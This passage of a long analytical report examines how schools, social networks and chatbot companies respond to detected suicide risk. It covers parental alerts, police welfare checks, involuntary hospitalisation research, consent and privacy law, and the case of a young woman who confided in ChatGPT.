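Gaggle's count is stricter, but it has a similar flaw. The company claims to have saved 1,408 lives in a year, a figure based partly on flagged content that showed a clear suicide plan. In the government survey for 2025, 6.2 million American adults and adolescents said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, and 48,789 people of all ages died by suicide. That is at most one death for every 127 people with a plan. At that rate, about 11 of Gaggle's 1,408 pupils would have died within the year without any alert. The pupils Gaggle counted may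 have been in more danger than the average person with a plan, but they would have to have been more than a hundred times as likely to die for the company's figure to be right.

GoGuardian also highlights the Neosho district in Missouri, where it says youth suicide rates were once 30 times the national average. The company says the district then adopted Beacon, alongside community programmes to meet children's physical and emotional needs, and reported no suicides in four years. The programmes may explain much of the change. Chance probably played a part too, because extreme rates in a small population rarely last. A district of 5,000 pupils with an ordinary rate of, say, 5 deaths per 100,000 a year would average one death every four years, and would have a 37% chance of none in any four-year period.

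Vendors could produce a better count, since they know which pupils they flagged and when. Districts have shown no more interest in measuring results. The district in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 281 of them about suicide. Officials there told Bryan and Lurye that they don't track how well the software works but believe it has saved lives.

### When home is the danger

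Parental alerts rely on the parent being safe to tell. Some teenagers are distressed because of a parent, and an alert could lead that parent to beat them or threaten to throw them out when they are least able to cope.

Bryan and Lurye describe a gay teenager in Vancouver who wrote in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents. Gaggle flagged the entry and alerted school staff. A counsellor who reads such an entry can see that calling home might be dangerous and talk to the teenager first. One Vancouver counsellor said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, so staff there use some judgement. When an app sends the same words directly to the parents, no one first considers whether that is safe.

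In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate for LGBTQ+ pupils told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle. In the Vancouver documents, reporters found at least six pupils whom alerts had potentially outed to school officials.

Such cases may be common among the young people these systems flag, because LGBTQ+ teenagers are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts and to look for support online. In the MMGuardian survey, parents described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse. The survey can't show how often an alert leads to abuse, because abusive parents are unlikely to volunteer for a study or report what happened.

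A notice that leaves out the conversation, like the one Trusted Contact sends, reduces the risk of outing someone, but it doesn't protect a teenager whose parent gets angry at the mere mention of self-harm. When the chat describes violence at home, human reviewers could hold back the alert and pass the case to someone trained in child protection. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement what its reviewers do when the supervising parent appears to be the danger.

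Letting users choose the recipient in advance would help more. Adults can choose badly, or name a partner who later becomes controlling, but they can change the contact. Trusted Contact isn't open to anyone under 18, and Meta's alerts go to the supervising parent, so a 15-year-old who wants to name an aunt or a teacher can't do so in either system.

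## Police welfare checks and involuntary hospital care

Calling the police is the most drastic response a platform has, because in the United States officers on a welfare check can take a person to hospital by force. It may also be the only response quick enough to interrupt a suicide attempt. Officers often know only what a dispatcher has told them, whereas Dana's sister could phone first before deciding whether to drive over.

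### From a report to a visit

Once a Facebook reviewer decides that a user is in imminent danger, the company has to work out where that user is. According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Facebook uses AI again to combine what it knows about the person's location and find the right emergency service. In the United States, it usually calls a local 911 centre, which decides whom to send.

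A chatbot company may know much less. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop may have given OpenAI little more than an email address, and an internet connection reveals only a rough location. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asks whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters, and doubts that it could find the user's local police unless the user had shared a location. A wrong guess would send officers to a stranger's door and leave the person in danger without help.

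One OpenAI referral gives some idea of what a company hands over, though it concerned alleged threats to other people. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave the FBI information about a user in Brazil, which the FBI forwarded to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The user denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Omitting the replies could also mislead officers in a suicide case, because they couldn't interpret a "yes" without seeing the question. Passing information through two governments would also be far too slow for someone who might make an attempt that night.

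Police powers during a welfare check depend on state law. Every American state allows hospitals to hold people against their will if mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the process in Pennsylvania. A worried relative or neighbour calls a public hotline, where an official decides whether the account is serious enough for an evaluation. Officials approve 84% of calls, and may turn one down because the caller didn't see or hear the behaviour in person.

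Police officers and physicians can have someone evaluated on their own authority, without going through the hotline. So when a platform phones the police, it avoids a check that Dana's sister would have to pass. The officer still has to assess the person at the door, but may arrive already believing that an expert system has found an emergency.

Police take the person to an emergency department, where a physician must evaluate them within two hours. The physician can order a stay of up to five days, often without consulting a psychiatrist. A longer stay needs a magistrate's approval. Elsewhere, 72 hours is a common limit for the first stay.

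### Facebook's numbers

Facebook and its parent company Meta have published four counts over the years.

| Period | Count | What the company was counting |
|---|---|---|
| First month, late 2017 | Over 100 | Wellness checks that began with the software |
| To September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Wellness checks that began with the software |
| Year to November 2018 | 3,500 | Reports to emergency responders that began with the software, outside Europe |
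| One year, published in 2026 | Over 19,000 | Referrals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, however they began |

The second and third figures are hard to reconcile. If both were up to date, Facebook made about 2,500 reports in two months, or about 40 a day, whereas MPR News calculates an average of about ten a day for the whole year. The September figure may have been old when Facebook published it, or a report may not be the same as a completed wellness check. The 2026 figure is more than five times the 2018 one, but it includes cases that a worried friend flagged first, so it doesn't show how much the number of automatically detected cases has grown.

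Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people "who needed help". Nobody outside Facebook could check this claim. The company didn't disclose how accurate its software was or how many of the 3,500 cases were real emergencies. It also didn't publish how many people responders couldn't find, took to hospital or injured.

Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told NPR that too much detail about the software might let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the list of warning phrases private, but a poor one for withholding the results of police visits, since knowing that, say, half were unnecessary wouldn't help anyone avoid detection.

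### Four police reports

In December 2018 Natasha Singer of the New York Times reviewed four police reports on cases in which Facebook had contacted officers. According to a summary by Advisory Board, a health care research company, officers in one case made a woman go to hospital for an evaluation although she told them she wasn't having suicidal thoughts. People who are suicidal sometimes deny it, so her answer doesn't prove that the flag was wrong. But the officers had to weigh her word against Facebook's without being able to see how Facebook had reached its conclusion.

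Singer also described a rescue in South Carolina. Two people had phoned the police about a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt, but they couldn't say where he was. Facebook located him from his phone's coordinates, and officers found him alive. In a Massachusetts case, Facebook's call came nearly an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and the man had already died.

Four reports can't show how often each result occurs among thousands of cases, but they suggest when a platform's call is most useful. In South Carolina, the danger was obvious to anyone watching, and Facebook gave the police the one fact they lacked. The woman sent to hospital had written a post that someone had to interpret, and Facebook had no special advantage in doing so.

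### When officers use force

A welfare check can injure or kill the person it is meant to protect. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* describes a woman in Louisville, Kentucky, who went on Facebook Live in January 2024 to vent after a bad day and said she wished she and her children could leave this earth. Someone called 911. She told the officers she wasn't going to hurt herself and would go to hospital with her sister, who was on the way. An officer pushed through the door and threw her to the ground, and the police took her to hospital anyway. She was out by the next day and spoke at a press conference.

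A viewer, not Facebook, seems to have made the call, but a company's report could easily have led to the same visit. Louisville has a programme that sends clinicians instead of police, but the woman later learned that her case hadn't qualified because the call came from a third party, as any call from a platform would.

MindSite News and student journalists at Northwestern University matched 911 calls about mental health with police records in 16 cities. They found almost 5,000 incidents over ten years in which officers used non-fatal force, or 78 for every death. The cities define force differently, and some count handcuffing or showing a Taser. The journalists don't report what share of all mental health calls ended in force, so readers can't work out the risk of a single visit from these figures.

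Black people made up 27% of Chicago's population but two-thirds of those on whom officers used force after such calls. Part of that gap may arise because most of the calls came from largely Black neighbourhoods on the south and west sides. A comparison with the people police visited would be fairer, but a Black user whose post is flagged still has reason to worry about police using force.

*National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States* (Ward et al., 2024) covers 10,308 police shootings. Shootings that followed a well-being call were 74% more likely to involve a fatal injury than those that followed a report of shots fired. The study excluded welfare checks in which nobody was shot, so this figure describes how likely people were to die once police had shot them, not how likely a welfare check was to lead to a death.

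An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

| | Well-being calls | Shots-fired calls |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Shootings | 10 | 100 |
| Deaths | 7 | 40 |
| Deaths per shooting | 70% | 40% |
| Deaths per 100,000 visits | 7 | 400 |

Here, a shooting during a welfare check is 75% more likely to be fatal, but a welfare check is 57 times less likely to end in a death. The real risk per check is unknown because nobody has a national count of them.

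The Washington Post counted 178 people whom officers killed over three years after someone had called the police to help them. The newspaper's broader database lists 2,053 people in a mental health crisis whom police killed between 2015 and 2024, but that total includes encounters that didn't begin with a request for help. The smaller count is closer to the risk a platform creates when it reports a user to the police. Those 178 deaths are few compared with the number of calls about people in distress that American police presumably answer, but a company that sends officers to thousands of users a year can't treat the danger as negligible.

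### What an involuntary hospital stay does

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied whether holding people in hospital makes them safer. They couldn't simply compare patients whom physicians held with those they released, because physicians try to hold the people in most danger. A higher death rate among the held patients might only reflect the danger they were already in.

Emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provide something close to an experiment. Several physicians work on the same shift, and whoever is free next takes the most urgent case, so which physician a patient sees is largely luck. A physician near the lenient end holds 64% of patients, and one near the strict end holds 93%.

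Suppose each of these two physicians sees 100 similar patients, and the strict one holds 29 more. Those 29 people are in hospital only because of which physician they happened to see. If the strict physician's patients then die more often, the extra stays are the likely cause. Emanuel and colleagues applied this reasoning by using each physician's tendency to hold people as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the result only by changing who gets a treatment. They calculated that tendency from the physician's other cases and compared only patients who could have seen the same set of physicians.

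The study covers 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. It excludes returning patients, children and older people because hospitals sometimes choose which physician evaluates them. Physicians held 78% of the patients. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of cases were judgment calls, in which some physicians would have held the person and others would not. The study's results apply to these judgment calls.

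| Judgment-call patients, within three months | If released | If held |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

So holding 100 such patients would lead to about one extra death. The deaths include accidental overdoses, so the study doesn't show that suicides alone nearly doubled.

The explanation may be that a hospital stay disrupts the rest of a person's life. More than half of those evaluated had held a job in the previous year. Among judgment-call patients, those whom physicians held later earned less, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that the stay led to more outpatient care or more regular use of medication, which could have offset the disruption. They also tested whether patients overdosed after losing their drug tolerance in hospital,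 and found no evidence that they did.

The design passed the main test of its central assumption because patients' characteristics helped predict whether they were held but not which physician they saw. Different physicians treat patients after admission, so a strict physician in the emergency department doesn't also provide worse care on the ward. Strict physicians may still differ in some other way that affects patients, such as how they talk to people they release.

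These findings don't apply to patients whom every physician would hold, because the study has no similar released patients to compare them with. A stay may well save lives in that group. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths in a simple comparison of everyone held with everyone released. This could be because a stay harms people in judgment-call cases and helps people in clear-cut ones, or because physicians hold people who start at lower risk and the stay then raises it.

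The study is less informative about platform referrals than about hospitals in general. It covers one county that holds an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, perhaps because a man who had previously been involuntarily hospitalised shot people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. It excludes anyone under 18, and police began only 22.5% of the cases. The researchers concede that this is too few to say with confidence that hospitalisation had no effect in those cases. They did so in a reply to a reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

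The released patients had also been through the journey to hospital, so the comparison can't measure any harm or benefit from the visit itself.

Half of the patients had reportedly attempted suicide, and physicians still disagreed about many cases. Someone like Dana, who had written two sad sentences and made no attempt, would probably be a judgment call or be sent home after the evaluation. If so, the Allegheny results are a strong reason not to start that process over a message that only hints at danger, but a much weaker reason to hold back when someone has already begun an attempt and needs medical treatment.

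### Helplines and mobile crisis teams

Helplines sometimes send emergency services too, including to people who don't want them. SAMHSA, which oversees the 988 line, has said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to contact with emergency services. Crisis Text Line has said the figure is under 1% of its conversations. Some of those people agree to the visit, so the share who get one without consent must be lower.

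The 988 line takes roughly 130,000 contacts a week. If 2% of those led to responders being sent, that would be 2,600 a week, compared with about 365 a week for Meta, which made 19,000 referrals in a year. Helplines may therefore send responders to more people than Meta does, but only after a counsellor has talked to them. Unlike a platform's reviewer, the counsellor can suggest a safer step or persuade the person to accept an ambulance.

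Many cities now have mobile crisis teams, in which clinicians or trained community members go to the person, often without police. *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises reduced crime* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) examines a Denver programme that sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls. Reports of the minor crimes the programme targeted fell by 34% in the areas it served, with no detectable rise in violent crime. This is good evidence that a city can send clinicians without making its streets less safe, but it doesn't show whether the people they visited were less likely to harm themselves.

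In Miami, the Freedom House team responds to crises in a mostly Black neighbourhood without involving police. MindSite News reports that it handled 116 crises in 2023. The team gave counselling and referrals to 35% of the people it saw and took 20% to hospital. These figures can't be fairly compared with those from Allegheny County, where physicians held 78% of the people they evaluated, because the two groups are too different. Freedom House may see many people whom nobody would have sent to an emergency department.

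A platform can't count on such a team being available. Albuquerque's doesn't work around the clock, so police still answer many calls there. Programmes like Louisville's exclude calls from third parties, presumably because a caller who isn't present can't say whether the visit is safe. Cities could make an exception for platform reports if a clinician phoned the person first. The call would also let the person clear up a misunderstanding, such as a quoted song lyric, before anyone came to the door.

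### OpenAI's policy on calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers might tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

Three weeks later, OpenAI proposed an exception for minors. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. But by the end of September the plan was less definite, and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was still working out when and how to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it couldn't reach a parent. The company promised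 to share only the information parents or responders needed to protect the teenager.

OpenAI had announced no change for adults by early December 2026. In its April 2026 account of its safety practices, it said it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it described crisis resources, notices to parents and the planned Trusted Contact feature, and said that in the most serious cases ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help themselves. Trusted Contact, which began in May 2026, doesn't send responders either.

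OpenAI's policy for minors is less clear. The company hasn't withdrawn Altman's statement, but it hasn't published a procedure for calling the authorities either. In August 2026, its help page on parental controls described notices that go to a parent or guardian. A parent who has linked an account therefore can't tell whether anyone would call for help if the notice went unread.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. These concerned possible violence, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI has begun reporting suicidal users. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is to cover violence and "other community safety issues", but OpenAI hasn't promised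 any specific figures.

The two rules can overlap when someone is suicidal and also threatens a partner. The rule on harm to others then applies, so the police may still hear about a user in a suicidal crisis. Officers can also ask for information. OpenAI received ten emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case, according to its report on government requests. Such requests nearly tripled in the following six months.

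### Should a chatbot company ever call?

Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they share with nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in the chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* argues that a human therapist would have had to report the danger.

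A therapist, though, knows the patient's history, can ask what the patient means, and can arrange a voluntary admission or phone the family, so the police are seldom the only option. The woman had parents, a friend and a therapist who might have helped if they had known. Her death is a powerful argument for telling someone, though less clearly for telling the police.

John Draper, who then directed the national helpline that became 988, praised Facebook for being ahead of other companies in suicide prevention. The helpline had received money from Facebook, but Draper also knew more from experience than most critics about what happens when help comes too late. A Facebook spokesperson said the company had decided to err on the side of getting resources to people quickly. That approach works well when the resource is a phone number on a screen, but a mistake can do serious harm when it is an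 armed officer.

According to Advisory Board, John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, called Facebook's system "black box medicine" because outsiders couldn't tell what it was detecting or whether the response suited the risk. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told NPR that such monitoring might be justified if its answers were reliable, the response was unlikely to cause additional harm, and the goal was important enough. Preventing suicide is easily important enough, but no chatbot company has published the error rates needed to judge reliability, and evidence from Allegheny County and from police records casts doubt on whether the response is unlikely to cause additional harm.

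A chatbot company would also work on a far larger scale than Facebook did in 2018. If OpenAI reported 1% of the estimated 1.5 million users who show explicit signs of risk each week, it would send responders to 15,000 people a week, compared with Meta's 19,000 referrals a year. Many of the visits would be unnecessary, and fear of a visit could keep other users from speaking openly.

Still, a rule against ever calling emergency services is hard to defend when a user says an attempt is under way, the company knows where the user is, and nobody closer can be reached. The user may die within the hour and mainly needs medical care. The company could ask the dispatcher for an ambulance, and say that its information comes from a chat and that it knows of no threat to anyone else. It could also tell the user that help is coming, so that a knock at the door is less of a shock.

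For a message like Dana's, a conversation is a better first step than a police visit. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to connect users with mental health experts, a hotline or an emergency contact. A counsellor who joined the chat with Dana's agreement could still call an ambulance if Dana needed one.

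## Consent, privacy and willingness to speak openly

A platform could ask users to consent to a counsellor's help while they are struggling, or months earlier, when they are calm and going through the app's settings. Many platforms do neither and rely on the terms of service that users accepted when they opened their accounts.

### Four levels of consent

A clause in the terms of service is the weakest form of consent. Facebook relied on one when it took its detection system worldwide in 2017, and WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU* reported that users wouldn't be able to opt out. People can't meaningfully agree to a system they have never heard of, and Facebook's users generally seem not to know that this one exists, according to *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021).

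Notice with a right to opt out is a little stronger. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (McKernan, Clayton and Walsh, 2018) recommends it for hospitals that use AI to predict suicide risk. The hospital would tell patients that the software reads private records such as psychiatric notes, that it can be wrong, and that it may lead to an intervention. Because the technology changes, the hospital would ask patients again each year whether they want to opt out.

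An opt-in feature, such as Trusted Contact, does nothing until the user switches it on. A plan agreed in advance goes further by letting the user decide who does what, and in what order. Dana might choose to see a helpline number first, then be asked directly about suicide, then have the app text Dana's sister. An ambulance would be sent only if Dana reported having started an attempt.

| Level of consent | What the user does | Example |
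|---|---|---|
| Clause in the terms of service | Accepts general terms, often unread | Facebook's detection |
| Notice with a right to opt out | Learns about the system and can refuse | Recommended for hospitals |
| Opt-in for each feature | Switches on one feature | Trusted Contact |
| Plan agreed in advance | Chooses the steps and their order | None of the platforms covered so far |

Trusted Contact comes closest to the last level, but OpenAI still decides when to send the notice and what to put in it.

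More serious responses should require stronger consent. A clause in the terms of service is enough for a helpline banner, which Dana can close, but it is a poor basis for sending the police. OpenAI asks adults for permission before it will contact a friend, yet Meta can send emergency services to Facebook users who have agreed only to its terms. Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm* reports that Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about people, including adults, whose chats with Meta AI suggest an imminent risk of suicide. Unless Meta asks those users first, it will again be using the most drastic response with the weakest consent.

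### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the British helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter add-on that scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. It looked for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and to advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's distress. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days of criticism, much of it from Twitter users with mental health problems, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

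Some objections to Radar were about consent. Subscribers had signed up, but nobody told the people whose tweets it scanned. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reports that these people could opt out by sending the charity a direct message. To do that, they first had to find out that Radar existed. Radar didn't meet even the lowest level of consent, because they had accepted Twitter's terms but had no agreement with Samaritans.

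Other objections were about safety. A petition warned that Radar would alert stalkers and bullies when their targets were at their lowest. Critics also feared that people would censor their tweets and lose a community that supported them. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014) cites the law lecturer Paul Bernal, who thought the real issue was the threat vulnerable people felt, more than privacy law.

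These objections need different remedies. Telling people that Radar was scanning them would have ended the secrecy, but it would probably have made more people censor themselves, and it wouldn't have stopped a bully from subscribing. Letting people choose who received alerts about them would have ended the secrecy and removed most of the danger from bullies.

Samaritans argued that it wasn't legally responsible for the data Radar used, and that the tweets were public anyway. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rejected both arguments in a letter published by the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs (*ICO*, 2015). The ICO reasoned that an email from a respected suicide prevention charity carries far more weight than the tweet it links to, especially if the person who wrote the tweet wasn't in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of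 alerts were genuine. The charity had tested Radar on many people, but most of them were connected to the project. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law, though it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed.

### Why Facebook held back in the EU

Fortune (2017) reported that when Facebook expanded its detection in November 2017, it left out the European Union because of "sensitivities" that Rosen declined to discuss. A New York Times article quoted in Techdirt's *Unintended Consequences Of EU's New Internet Privacy Rules* (2018) explained that Facebook would have had to ask Europeans for permission to use sensitive health data, including data about their mental state.

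The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, bans processing health data unless an exception applies. The ban can cover health information that a company infers. A label marking Dana as a suicide risk concerns Dana's health, even though Dana's two sentences don't mention an illness. Bernal told WIRED that by flagging someone, Facebook would be creating new sensitive data about that person.

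Three of the exceptions could matter here. The first is explicit consent, which has to be specific and informed, so a clause in the terms of service isn't enough. The second, vital interests, allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It was written for cases such as an unconscious patient. Most people whom a platform flags could be asked for consent, and a platform that scans everyone's posts does not yet know whose life is in danger. The exception fits much better when a reviewer sees an attempt under way, gets no reply and gives an ambulance service the person's location. The third exception covers substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people affected.

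Facebook chose the public interest exception when it approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, in early 2019. It wanted to scan posts on Facebook and Instagram and pass the details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. The Commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Instagram's head of policy for Europe, Tara Hopkins, acknowledged concerns that the software might be judging people's mental health, but maintained that running it was in the public interest (GDPR.Report, *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram*, 2020).

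Facebook held back its system from the EU after the regulator raised concerns. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, said Facebook had accepted that the project needed more thought, according to The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021). Celedonia and colleagues describe the system as banned in the EU, which is too strong.

In November 2020 Facebook introduced a reduced version of the software in the EU that could only moderate content. Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram, explains in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that it could stop Instagram from recommending a post, or delete the post if it clearly broke the rules, but couldn't send it to a reviewer who might get the writer help. The compromise protected other users from upsetting posts but did little for the people who wrote them. Mosseri adds that over three months in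 the United States, software first detected more than 80% of the accounts the company referred to local organisations and emergency services. This suggests Europeans were missing a good deal of outreach, though it doesn't show how much of that outreach would have helped.

After talks with the UK's health department and data protection regulator, Meta began in April 2022 to send flagged British posts to reviewers who could contact emergency services. The UK had left the EU but kept the GDPR's rules on health data almost unchanged. The law's wording therefore probably did not rule this out, and the outcome seems to have depended on what regulators and health authorities would accept.

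### A clinician's duty and a platform's choice

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, clinicians and insurers, but generally not social networks or chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people tell chatbots intimate things without knowing how long the company will keep them or whether it will use them for training.

A doctor or therapist normally needs a patient's consent to share what the patient says. The main exception is danger to the patient or to others. McKernan and colleagues describe the usual test for imminent suicide risk as intent, a plan and the means. Dana's two sentences show none of these, so a therapist would keep them private and ask more questions. Therapists commonly explain the exception at the start of treatment, so patients have some idea of what could lead to a phone call, while users of a platform can't know where its threshold is.

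Celedonia and colleagues compare Facebook with a teacher who must report signs of abuse. They argue that Facebook goes beyond that role because it collects sensitive data and acts on it much as a mental health provider would, but without a provider's training or ethical oversight. They favour the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of treating platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users.

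A duty of loyalty would help by ruling out alerts that serve mainly to protect the company from blame, but it wouldn't determine when the company should break a confidence. Clinicians make that decision after talking to the patient, and they answer for it under enforceable professional and legal duties.

### What people say they would accept

*Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents’ Digital Media Use* (Biernesser, Zelazny and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 adolescents in treatment for recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 12 parents and 10 clinicians, all connected with one outpatient programme in Pennsylvania. The researchers described a system that would scan an adolescent's messages and posts, with the family's permission, and alert the adolescent's clinician to signs of risk.

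Most of the adolescents had mixed feelings about monitoring. Some compared it to having someone record all their phone calls. Others used a second Instagram account to be themselves with a few trusted friends, and feared losing that. But all agreed that monitoring is necessary when safety is at stake, for instance after someone discloses self-harm. They preferred software to a human reader, because the clinician would then see only the worrying passages. They also doubted that software could distinguish a joke about wanting to die from a serious statement.

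The study is too small to show how common these views are, and it leaves out adolescents who avoid treatment, who may well object more strongly. But it shows that someone can dislike surveillance and still want help in a crisis. The adolescents accepted a narrow arrangement involving software, a clinician they already knew, and permission beforehand, so their answers don't show support for alerts to parents or the police.

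*Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from October 2019, in which 529 Americans rated their support for schools monitoring pupils' social media on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Group | Number surveyed | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults, 18 to 22 | 206 | 3.84 |
| Parents | 205 | 4.91 |
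| Teachers | 77 | 4.92 |
| School administrators | 41 | 4.76 |

Many of the young adults were strongly for or strongly against monitoring, which their average doesn't show. Respondents who weren't heterosexual were less supportive than others (4.01 versus 4.55), which makes sense given the risk that an alert will out someone. The survey covered monitoring for violence and bullying as well as mental health, so respondents who supported monitoring didn't necessarily support suicide detection.

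Adults who have lived through a suicidal crisis appear less often in this research. Saltz and Leibowicz consulted some and report that emergency intervention can be fraught, especially for minorities at greater risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospital care.

### Do people say less when someone may be listening?

People may stop mentioning suicide if they expect an alert, a police visit or a hospital stay. This chilling effect is plausible and would be serious, but nobody seems to have measured it directly on a platform.

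| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged Koko users who weren't "very likely" to contact a crisis service | 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police | Reasons people gave soon after a worrying post |
| American students, 2021 | Six in ten would be uncomfortable saying online what they really think if they knew someone was monitoring them | How people expect to feel |
| Adolescents in the Pennsylvania study | Some thought people would pretend to be happy | A prediction about behaviour |
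| Parents who got an MMGuardian alert | About a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust | A parent's impression |

The student figure comes from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Burke, Triplett and colleagues cite. Of the four results, Koko's is the most convincing, because its users were in distress at the time and facing a real choice. The Koko trial also came closest to testing this fear experimentally, because the app reassured people who were afraid of a police visit. But its replies covered many other worries, so the trial can't show how much of the rise in use of crisis services came from that reassurance.

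A study could directly measure whether the prospect of an alert makes people less open by comparing what similar people disclose with and without it. Otherwise, a company could mistake users' silence about suicide for a drop in the number of people at risk, because its count would fall in either case.

Whether alerting relatives is worthwhile depends partly on how many people stop speaking openly because of it. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. After the company starts alerting relatives, 100 of the 1,000 stop mentioning the subject, and the company sends alerts about 50 of the other 900. Two people have gone silent for every alert, so for the policy to help overall, the average alert has to do more than twice as much good as the average silence does harm. Silence could be very harmful if the chatbot was steering people towards care. The loss would be much smaller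 if the conversations were leading nowhere, and some people might even turn to a friend instead.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman whose death NPR reported in August 2026, confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. She died by suicide in February 2025.

In an essay quoted by the philosophy blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, writes that her daughter "broke her pact with Harry" two months before her death and confided in her parents. The NPR headline, that she "told no one" except ChatGPT, is therefore a little too simple, although her parents knew only that something was wrong, not how bad it was.

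An alert might well have helped. Rottenberg was living with her parents, who were already trying to get her care, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Few recipients of such an alert would be better prepared to respond. They could have learned from it that the danger was greater than they thought, and asked her about it directly or urged her to tell her therapist.

But Trusted Contact didn't exist yet, and it would have worked only if Reiley's daughter had signed up. Reiley now sees how ashamed her daughter was of struggling after a successful career. Someone determined to hide a crisis may be the least likely to name a contact, which is a serious weakness of any opt-in system. An alert sent without her consent wouldn't have required her to sign up, but if she had known about such alerts beforehand, she might have told ChatGPT less.

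Reiley doesn't believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but she thinks that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, "and she might be alive today" (Chatterjee, 2026, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*). If so, fear of being reported could have helped her by keeping her from confiding in ChatGPT. Nobody can know, because she might have told no one. A single death is also a poor guide to policy, because newspapers rarely report on people who got through a bad night because they could confide in a chatbot without being reported.

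ChatGPT did advise Rottenberg to see a therapist and gave her the 988 number. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has herself struggled with suicidal thoughts, read the conversations for NPR. She said the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would like a trained person to be able to join such a conversation.

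Both suggestions could work without an earlier opt-in, because the chatbot could ask for consent when the subject comes up. It might ask Dana who would be easiest to tell, and offer to help with the first message. There is no evidence yet that this works, or that Trusted Contact does. OpenAI told NPR of "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but shared no figures. If the user refuses and is in immediate danger, the company faces the same decision as a clinician, but with much less information.

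### Minors

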